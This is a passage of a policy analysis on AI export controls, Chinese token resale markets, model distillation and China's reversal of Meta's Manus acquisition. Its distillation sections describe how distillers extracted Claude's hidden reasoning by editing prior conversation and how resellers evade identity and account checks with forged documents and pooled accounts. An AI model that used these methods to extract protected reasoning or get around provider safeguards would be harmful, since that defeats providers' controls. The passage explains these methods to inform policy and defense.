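Both were an awkward fit for an order covering every foreigner. Is-informed letters usually deal with exports to particular companies. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern about military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked for the evidence behind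 the finding. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

A more basic problem is that these provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. If using a hosted model is none of the three, the provisions gave Commerce no power to require a license for it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the model's weights, access to the running model, and the answers it produces.

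Sending unpublished weights abroad is clearly an export, and showing them to a foreign employee in the United States is probably a deemed export. But a customer who uses a hosted model never receives the weights. A control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's staff, perhaps including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

**Access inside the United States.** A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access isn't enough. A Fable 5 user types a question and reads an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code.

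The essay also compares models to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of learning something about a model from its answers should likewise not be enough to count as a release. This argument applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code to another country is still an export.

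For users who access hosted models from abroad, BIS's treatment of cloud services matters more. BIS's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat giving customers remote use of software as providing a service, as long as the provider transfers no software or technology. Mayer Brown points out that all three opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. BIS also chose not to restrict API access in the 2025 Diffusion Rule, which is consistent with the opinions but doesn't prove that it lacked the power to do so.

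The Remote Access Security Act is modest evidence for the same conclusion. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed new authority to regulate remote access, but only the House has passed it, and Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The general rule on remote access to chips that BIS wrote in November is further evidence, because it required licenses for supplying the chips to data centers, not for using them.

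The government could argue that access amounts to a release because a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But distillation produces a new model with different weights, and most users never attempt it. At best, the argument would justify controls on bulk access by AI developers, which would be much narrower than a ban on every foreign user.

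Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers may be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. If a model explained how to make a listed machine tool, its answer could meet that definition, and the provider would clearly have released it to the user. This theory is consistent with BIS's opinions on cloud services, because the 2014 opinion accepted that a provider might export technology while providing a service.

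However, the theory fits the June order poorly. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Even the exploit in Amazon's report might not have counted as a controlled item, since BIS's rules on intrusion software generally don't cover exploits themselves. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have had to defend a total ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

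Anthropic had a possible defense under § 734.7, because the EAR exclude published software. This defense looks weak, although the Harvard Law Review essay calls it plausible. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, but subscribers could only use the model and received no copy of the software to pass on.

Treasury's sanctions are better suited than export controls to controlling services. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, so Treasury wouldn't have to show that a provider had exported an item. But the main sanctions law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

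Under the existing rules, Commerce had a strong case for controlling model weights, an arguable one for some model answers, and a weak one for ordinary access to hosted models. The government could strengthen its position by getting the Remote Access Security Act through the Senate or by issuing a public rule that defines which answers it considers controlled technology.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

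Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order, and indicated that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The Act's limits on judicial review would have been a further obstacle to its suit.

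Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether access to a model is an export. A future case could also end without a ruling, because an order can do most of its damage in days and a developer that wants it lifted may prefer to negotiate with the government rather than sue.

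### When a Singapore agent calls the model for the Shenzhen firm

The same rules apply to delegation, in which the Singapore logistics company's agent uses the Virginia model under its own account and returns a finished shipping plan to the Shenzhen firm.

Under BIS's cloud opinions, the Virginia provider is supplying a service to a customer in Singapore. The plan contains routes, dates and prices, which are not technology for making or using a controlled item. Neither company needs an export license. The provider's terms may forbid the Singapore company from serving Chinese clients, but doing so would breach the contract without violating export controls.

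The answer would probably be the same if the client were Huawei, because the Entity List restricts items and a shipping plan isn't an item. The answer is less clear if Huawei asks for a new agent framework. Unpublished code that a model in Virginia writes and sends abroad could be software subject to the EAR, in which case delivering it to Huawei would require a license.

Treasury sanctions and the controls on supporting missile programs or military intelligence could still apply to the service itself.

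Now suppose the Shenzhen firm asks for instructions for making a controlled machine tool. If the model's answer counts as technology, the provider exports it to Singapore, and the logistics company reexports it by forwarding it to Shenzhen. The EAR treat an item that passes through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination, so the provider could need a license for China even though its only customer is in Singapore. The provider may not know about the Chinese client, but it can see the request, and it could refuse such requests from everyone without checking nationality.

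An order like that of June 12 would stop this arrangement earlier. Because the Singapore company is foreign, the provider would need a license to serve it, whoever its clients were.

The hardest case would arise if Commerce then exempted a list of trusted companies, as it did on June 26, and included the Singapore company. The June exemption covered the listed organizations and their employees but did not mention their clients. If the Singapore agent only passed the firm's prompts to the model and returned the replies, the firm would in effect be using the model, and Commerce could treat this as an unlicensed reexport. If the agent used the model for one step in preparing a shipping plan, the firm would be more like the client of a consultant who uses restricted software. The EAR do not define access to a model, so they do not clearly distinguish these two arrangements.

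The provider's liability could also depend on what it knew or deliberately ignored. The A2A messages would not identify the Shenzhen firm to the provider, but the prompt might, since a request to plan a shipment often includes the sender's name and address.

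## Resold access and copying models through their answers

If the provider in Virginia won't accept the Shenzhen firm as a customer, the firm can buy access from a reseller in China. It pays in yuan, sends its own prompts and gets the model's answers. Sellers are easy to find. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants resell American models, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Resellers' customers include programmers, students, and AI developers that use the answers for distillation.

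The resellers mostly get around the providers' own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI turn away customers in China under their terms of service. No general export control bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT, although *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, says the US government bars them.

### Suppliers, intermediaries and buyers

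Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which nearly everyone handles only one or two steps. Suppliers collect accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards. Intermediaries, which Chinese users call transfer stations, pool the accounts and forward customers' requests through servers abroad. The buyers are developers, professors, students, companies, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell on shopping sites such as Taobao.

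*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that many transfer stations run on the same two open-source programs, with unusually many copies in Hong Kong and Singapore. The largest reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another operator, CloseAI, says its clients include Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

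Nobody has a reliable count of the servers involved. Markovic's (2026) article is headlined *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but its summary gives the number as "over 10,800".

Resold access is usually much cheaper than the official service. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%, and found that customers typically paid one yuan (about 14 US cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found even lower prices. The cheapest service he tracked had a median discount of 97.8%, and one package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60).

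Part of the discount comes from free trial credits, unused quotas and flat-rate subscriptions that several customers share. Some accounts were bought with stolen credit cards and cost the reseller almost nothing. Other resellers cheat by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's official service scored 84%.

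Most customers pay through WeChat or Alipay. In Chainalysis' survey of 100 services, 40 also took cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis thinks buyers may have wanted quick access to those models, but it could not confirm this.

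Resellers may also earn money from their customers' logs. An agent's log can contain a company's code, the model's attempts to change it and the user's corrections, all useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that logs were the real source of profit, but she could not verify this. Anthropic has since accused Chinese AI developers of buying transcripts from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the accusation is true, there is a market for logs, but its size is unknown.

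### Why the provider can't see the user

Requests to a hosted model have a standard format, with a key that identifies an account but nothing that identifies the person who wrote them. A transfer station can therefore forward the Shenzhen firm's request under one of its own accounts, and the provider sees only a valid request from, say, Singapore. Encryption does not prevent this, because it protects the connection on each side of the transfer station separately, so the station's operator can read every request and answer that passes through.

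Legitimate services such as OpenRouter also stand between users and providers. Companies use them to compare prices or to switch models during an outage, so a provider can't treat every intermediary as a fraud.

The intermediary cannot hide the prompts, since the model has to read them. CNAS points out that providers can therefore still check them for suspicious content. These checks work better for distillation than for ordinary use, where a freight request that mentions Shenzhen could come from a Singapore company with a Chinese supplier.

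### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission.

The simplest method is imitation. A developer might collect the teacher's solutions to 100,000 programming problems and adjust the student's weights until it writes similar ones. Solutions are more useful if they include the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer, so many American providers hide it or show only a summary.

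A teacher model can also write practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the student model's attempts. Grading lets the student learn by trial and error, so it may find solutions that the teacher never wrote.

Experiments suggest that a capable student model can learn a lot from relatively few examples. In 2025 Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 32-billion-parameter Chinese model on 17,000 examples of long reasoning. Its score on a difficult high school mathematics competition rose from about 17% to 57%. Examples with wrong answers worked almost as well, lowering accuracy by only 3.2%, but shuffling or deleting the reasoning steps lowered it much more. The model seems to have learned mainly how to organize long reasoning, using mathematics from its earlier training.

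Anthropic measured how much access to a model's hidden reasoning helps someone trying to copy the model. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 percentage points. The comparison does not show how much the student gained from Claude overall, because a good student could have solved many of the problems before the training.

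The student model gains skills mainly in the areas its developer asked the teacher about. In an earlier Berkeley experiment, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that student models picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its factual knowledge. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. But if its developer publishes the weights, others can distill from the student without an account at the original provider.

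### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges would not look unusual for a single account, since an agent that takes a step every 12 seconds makes that many requests in a little over two hours.

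Anthropic found the accounts by comparing them with one another. Some shared payment methods or sent requests at coordinated times, and many repeated variations of the same prompt. The company traced the campaigns through network addresses and other data about the requests, and some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It is hard to explain these patterns as everyday programming work.

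The developers used the same resale market as other customers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September it published much higher figures for Alibaba and accused seven Chinese developers in all. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives minimum counts for five of them. Because Anthropic observed them for different lengths of time, the daily averages are easier to compare:

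| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

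On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that Chinese companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. According to CyberScoop, the advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

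The best-documented replies come from the Chinese government rather than the companies. EconoTimes quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Responding to earlier accusations, the Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property (TechRadar, 2026). Neither reply addresses the account data that Anthropic described.

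### What the counts leave out

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a company's model improved. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 billion tokens for one of the datasets DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. CNAS concludes that the extracted data would be larger by orders of magnitude even if the three companies had divided it among themselves.

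MiniMax actually accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. At Lambert's estimated length per exchange, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 dataset contains. Those tokens could still have been valuable, but their number does not show that Claude was a major source of DeepSeek's progress. The July figures are more concerning because DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in those two weeks.

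Directly measuring how much a model gains from distillation would require training it twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says outsiders have neither the data nor the unfinished models, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in programming and science, possibly because those subjects are easy to distill, but their developers may also have put more effort into them because they are commercially useful.

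CNAS argues that well-funded companies would be unlikely to run such large campaigns if they gained nothing. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show by how much. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic knows more about the traffic than outsiders do, but it also competes with these companies and supports chip controls, and its claim strengthens the case for those controls.

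Distillation weakens chip controls in one respect, because the teacher runs on American companies' chips. The student's developer still needs chips for training, but imitation may not take many. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so one pass over 400 billion tokens would take less than 3% as much computing for a model of the same size. Building a strong student in the first place takes far more computing, as does training by trial and error. Chip controls can therefore limit how good the student is before distillation begins, but they do little to stop a developer with a good student from training it on a competitor's answers.

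### Checks on customers

The big American providers have different rules for Chinese-owned customers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused any company that is more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, even if it operates elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but prohibits distillation. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In June, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

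Anthropic's ownership rule makes it harder for a large company to buy access openly through a subsidiary, but it doesn't help when the named customer is a reseller. The Atlantic Council therefore wants every reseller and business customer in the chain to disclose its owners. Honest intermediaries could comply, but transfer stations that use false identities would have no reason to.

In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian reports that suppliers respond by using forged documents or recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the check. Criminals may later use the recruits' identities for other frauds. Qian mentions an earlier black market in which people's iris scans sold for under $30. If the check added a similar amount to the price of a Claude account, it would hardly affect a reseller that kept the account for months,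 but it would matter much more to one whose account Anthropic closed the same day.

Identity checks therefore depend on quick detection. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the first attempt, according to 许. But each provider sees only part of the traffic. For example, customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts and answers with model developers. Companies also worry that sharing information about suspicious customers could violate antitrust or privacy law. CNAS proposes that the government clarify those laws and that providers share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so they can find matches without revealing the text.

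### Limits on visible reasoning

Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful for distillation. On its newer models, it prevents customers from editing the earlier conversation around a record of Claude's reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to extract the reasoning. Anthropic first applied this restriction to new API accounts, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers all API accounts. Separate classifiers block other attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic limits repeat offenders' usage more tightly.

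Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This early evidence covers only activity that Anthropic can detect. But the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which a person familiar with the company partly blamed on American safeguards, suggests these defenses have had some effect.

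The defenses have drawbacks for Anthropic and its customers. Some developers had to update their software, and the classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive. It also says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

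A model's answers can still be useful for training when its provider limits how much of its reasoning users see. In Anthropic's own test, the student model trained on summaries still solved 71.8% of the problems, and a distiller can also learn from an agent's finished code and tool calls. Distillers can also switch to less protected models. Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta, so one provider's protections may shift some of the copying to other providers.

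### Proposed sanctions

Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale. CNAS still wants BIS to put transfer stations on the Entity List, but concedes that this might not stop American providers from processing the stations' requests, since access to a model is probably not an export.

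CNAS therefore also proposes an executive order under the main sanctions law. The government could first forbid American companies from providing AI services to named Chinese developers, and block the intermediaries' assets. If the distillation continued, the government could impose full sanctions on the developers too. Separately, a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April.

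Sanctions would do the most damage to companies with business outside China. Anthropic noted in a letter to lawmakers that Alibaba operates in the United States and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. That makes Alibaba more vulnerable than an anonymous reseller, but sanctioning it could cause a serious dispute with Beijing. Uren cites a Reuters report that the administration considered adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List but held back to avoid escalating tensions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions.

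Some resellers may already be breaking the law. According to CNAS, using false credentials or stolen accounts may amount to wire fraud or unauthorized computer access under American law. Many transfer stations are also illegal in China, which requires AI services to register, but Qian found that officials rarely punish them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so even if Microsoft wins, it may need cooperation from several governments.

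### Whether enforcement can break the market

Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Washington has the tools to go after resellers. Investigators can find them because they advertise openly and need payment services. CNAS adds that the servers, shopping platforms and payment channels are concentrated in a few places, mostly in Asia. Pressure on those businesses could shut down many resellers at once.

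Uren expects resellers to adapt to anything short of a ban on everyone. He thinks the June order on Fable and Mythos would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because it cut off all customers. Qian explains that smaller measures are less effective because the suppliers and customers remain after Anthropic closes a transfer station's accounts, and another operator can connect them within hours. The Chinese government, which could act against payments in yuan, has shown little interest in stopping the trade.

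Prices in the first half of 2026 support Uren. Resellers offered large discounts, but if the providers' checks had made access scarce, they should have been able to charge more than the official price, as smugglers often do. In exchange for the discounts, buyers risked getting a weaker model and gave up their privacy. However, most of this evidence predates Anthropic's new defenses, and there is no comparable series of prices since then. A lasting rise in prices, or more frequent interruptions, would be a sign that enforcement was working.

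Enforcement is more likely to work against distillation than against resale in general. A developer that wants millions of similar answers has to keep many accounts working, and a provider can recognize its prompts. Anthropic can make the resulting dataset smaller or more expensive by closing only some of those accounts. A large developer may also have foreign investors and customers to lose.

Someone who wants an assistant for everyday work needs only one account at a time. The Shenzhen firm's requests for freight prices would look like those of any other logistics company. If its reseller disappeared, the firm could try another or run Kimi K3 on rented chips. The second option would also keep its shipping records out of a reseller's logs.

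## China's order to undo the sale of the agent company Manus

A company that buys an AI developer gets its code, staff and customers, whereas distillation copies some of a model's abilities. In December 2025 the American company Meta bought the agent company Manus for about $2 billion. Manus's Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore a few months earlier. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), China had never before reversed a completed deal under its foreign investment security review.

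### From Beijing to Singapore

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company called Butterfly Effect followed around 2023. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, notes that the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

Manus opened to invited users in March 2025, and people were soon reselling the invitation codes. It could browse websites on a computer in the cloud and carry out tasks such as booking tickets or analyzing shares. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) recounts that observers disagreed about whether it was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of existing models and tools. The company never published enough detail to settle the question. If Manus was such a combination, its main technical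 asset was an agent framework, which competitors could rebuild much more easily than a leading model.

That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Over the summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations. Pressure from American investors may have been one reason. Since January 2025, US rules have banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes how investors have responded by asking companies with Chinese origins to relocate key staff, close their Chinese entities and stop serving Chinese customers.

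By December, Manus had annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies did not disclose the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion or more. According to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026), Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. These terms suited Washington, but Morgan Lewis suggests that officials in Beijing may see such terms as evidence of a coordinated effort to take technology out of China.

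### The investigation and the order

On January 8, 2026, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the ministry would examine Meta's purchase of Manus with other agencies. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* gives an English text of his answer, which mentions rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. The *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering whether moving Manus's staff and technology to Singapore, and then selling the company to Meta, had required an export license.

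In March, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China for the time being. The advice was not a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

China's top economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued the order on April 27. In a single sentence, it prohibited the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. The NDRC gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

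The two companies separated anyway. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal systems, and in August Manus announced it would become independent again. On October 8, Manus's parent company said it had raised more than $500 million after the unwinding, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

### The laws China could have used

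The obvious tool was China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, under which a company needs official approval to send a restricted technology abroad. The government had last revised the catalogue in July 2025, months before Meta bought Manus. It added a technology for making battery materials, removed three entries and changed one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

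Morgan Lewis found no entry in the catalogue for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. The closest match is entry 086501X, on information processing. It includes personalized recommendation technology, which China added in 2020. It also covers speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces, but only those designed specifically for Chinese or for the languages of China's minorities. If the freight company in Shenzhen wrote its own agent framework and sent the code to a customer in Singapore, it would probably not need approval under the catalogue unless the framework included, say, a speech interface designed for Chinese.

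Whether two other sets of rules applied depends on facts that the authorities have not made public. China's data laws, which restrict sending "important data" abroad, could have applied if Manus had taken such data to Singapore. The outbound investment rules could have applied if the Beijing company had contributed money, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore company.

The NDRC used a fourth tool, the foreign investment security review, which has existed in its current form since January 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important information technology or "key technologies". Under these rules, an investor with less than half of the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the business's decisions, staff, finances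 or technology.

The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last stage. They can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, officials can order them to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Officials can also examine deals that nobody reported, and the parties can't challenge the decision in court.

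It is less clear how China's foreign investment review could apply to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) treats this as an open question. Chambers offers a plausible answer. The law covers "indirect" investment, and the NDRC referred to a project rather than to shares in a particular company. Officials may therefore have treated the product, technology and team that began in Beijing as one continuing business, whichever company owned it. The NDRC has not confirmed this reasoning.

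### Why the choice of law matters

Many lawyers and policy analysts had expected the government to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs. But O'Melveny points out that neither export controls nor data rules would have let officials reverse a change of ownership. Competition law could have, but a competition review is slow, and the regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish an explanation. The security review let the NDRC act without identifying a controlled technology or explaining the danger.

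The order therefore does not establish that agent software is subject to Chinese export controls. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks Manus's algorithms and its methods for coordinating several models raised serious export control concerns. Officials may have shared those concerns, but the commerce ministry has not announced any finding that Manus broke an export rule. The order sets a precedent on who may own an agent company with Chinese origins, but does not settle whether such a company may send its code to a foreign customer. Morgan Lewis suggests technology licensing as one alternative that would attract less scrutiny than an acquisition.

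Export controls would also have carried heavier penalties, including criminal liability. Trivium China thinks Beijing may need to combine export controls with the investment review to send a stronger message to other companies.

### What the separation could return

Ownership was the easiest part of the sale to reverse, though arranging the reversal took months. In June, Manus's early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Bi's *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, adds that Tencent expected to buy the largest stake but remain a minority shareholder, and that Benchmark would not take part. The investors in the October round included Tencent and two other early backers, HSG and ZhenFund. The amount Meta got back is not public.

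Manus was larger after the separation than before it. Its annualized revenue grew from $100 million to about $500 million by June. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) cites an earlier report that the parent company was seeking a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. But much of the growth happened while Meta owned the company, and one person familiar with Manus told the *Financial Times* that the growth might not last outside Meta.

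There is much less evidence about the source code. Meta owned Manus for about five months before separating their systems. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) describes an internal memo instructing Meta's employees to move their Manus projects to Meta's own systems and start no new ones. That ended their use of the product, but it doesn't show whether Meta had copied the code or deleted any copies. The NDRC's one-sentence order did not mention code, and neither the governments nor the companies have announced an independent check of Meta's systems.

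It is also unclear how many staff came back. Manus said when it announced the sale that part of its team would join Meta, but it has not published a count of those who returned. Even if an order returns shares to their former owners, engineers can still resign and take jobs at Meta. Manus, which left China in 2025, now plans to hire both there and abroad, so some of its future work may take place in China.

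Know-how is the hardest thing for an order to recover. O'Melveny reports that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by the time of the order. Meta's engineers may have learned how Manus divides a long task into steps, which tools its agents use most, and where they tend to fail, all of which they could remember without keeping any files. Knowledge also went the other way, because Manus's staff had access to Meta's internal data systems until the end of May. Neither company has said what its engineers learned. The order more clearly denied Meta the team's future work, which matters a good deal for software that changes every few weeks.

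User data is the best documented of the five. In Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), dated August 11, the company announced that it would delete data that certain users had generated since December 29, the day of the sale. It said this would satisfy regulators in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. According to Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026), affected accounts that predated the sale would remain but lose any tasks created or updated since then, along with permissions to connect to other services. Accounts opened after the sale would disappear entirely, as would those whose email address or other details users had changed.

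Users could download a backup before Manus began deleting their data on August 23 and restore it from August 25, so the deletion mainly broke the link with the period of Meta's ownership. It didn't bring the data to China, because Manus stores it in the United States and Singapore. Manus's notices describe its own accounts and provide no evidence about any copies Meta might have made.

### Whether the order protected Chinese technology

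Zhou argues that the order kept a strategic asset from strengthening American technology at China's expense. Chambers adds that China's data, engineers, infrastructure and cheap electricity help startups grow, and that the country loses the benefit if the successful ones sell themselves to American companies. A buyer may also want to remove a future competitor. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan and colleagues that the ban mirrors American export controls and investment restrictions.

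The argument is stronger for the company than for its software. Meta had five months to study the code, and other developers can build similar frameworks. The team behind a popular agent is harder to replace, and so are its paying customers, but the order did not bring either back to China. For now, Manus still operates from Singapore. In June it was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong listing. It won't begin that process before 2027.

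Trivium China warns that the order could weaken the industry it was meant to protect. If founders can't tell which technology transfers are illegal, they may take fewer risks, move abroad earlier or avoid starting companies in China. But the government also has reason to act, because more important companies such as DeepSeek might otherwise follow Manus out of the country.

No one has yet measured the effect on founders. Manus's founders lost an American buyer, but the company raised more than $500 million within six months of the order. A less successful startup might not have found investors willing to replace Meta. Other restrictions could also influence founders' decisions. In April, Bloomberg reported that China was considering requiring leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American investment. The securities regulator is also discouraging the offshore holding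 companies that many Chinese startups use, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*.

### How far moving a headquarters still helps

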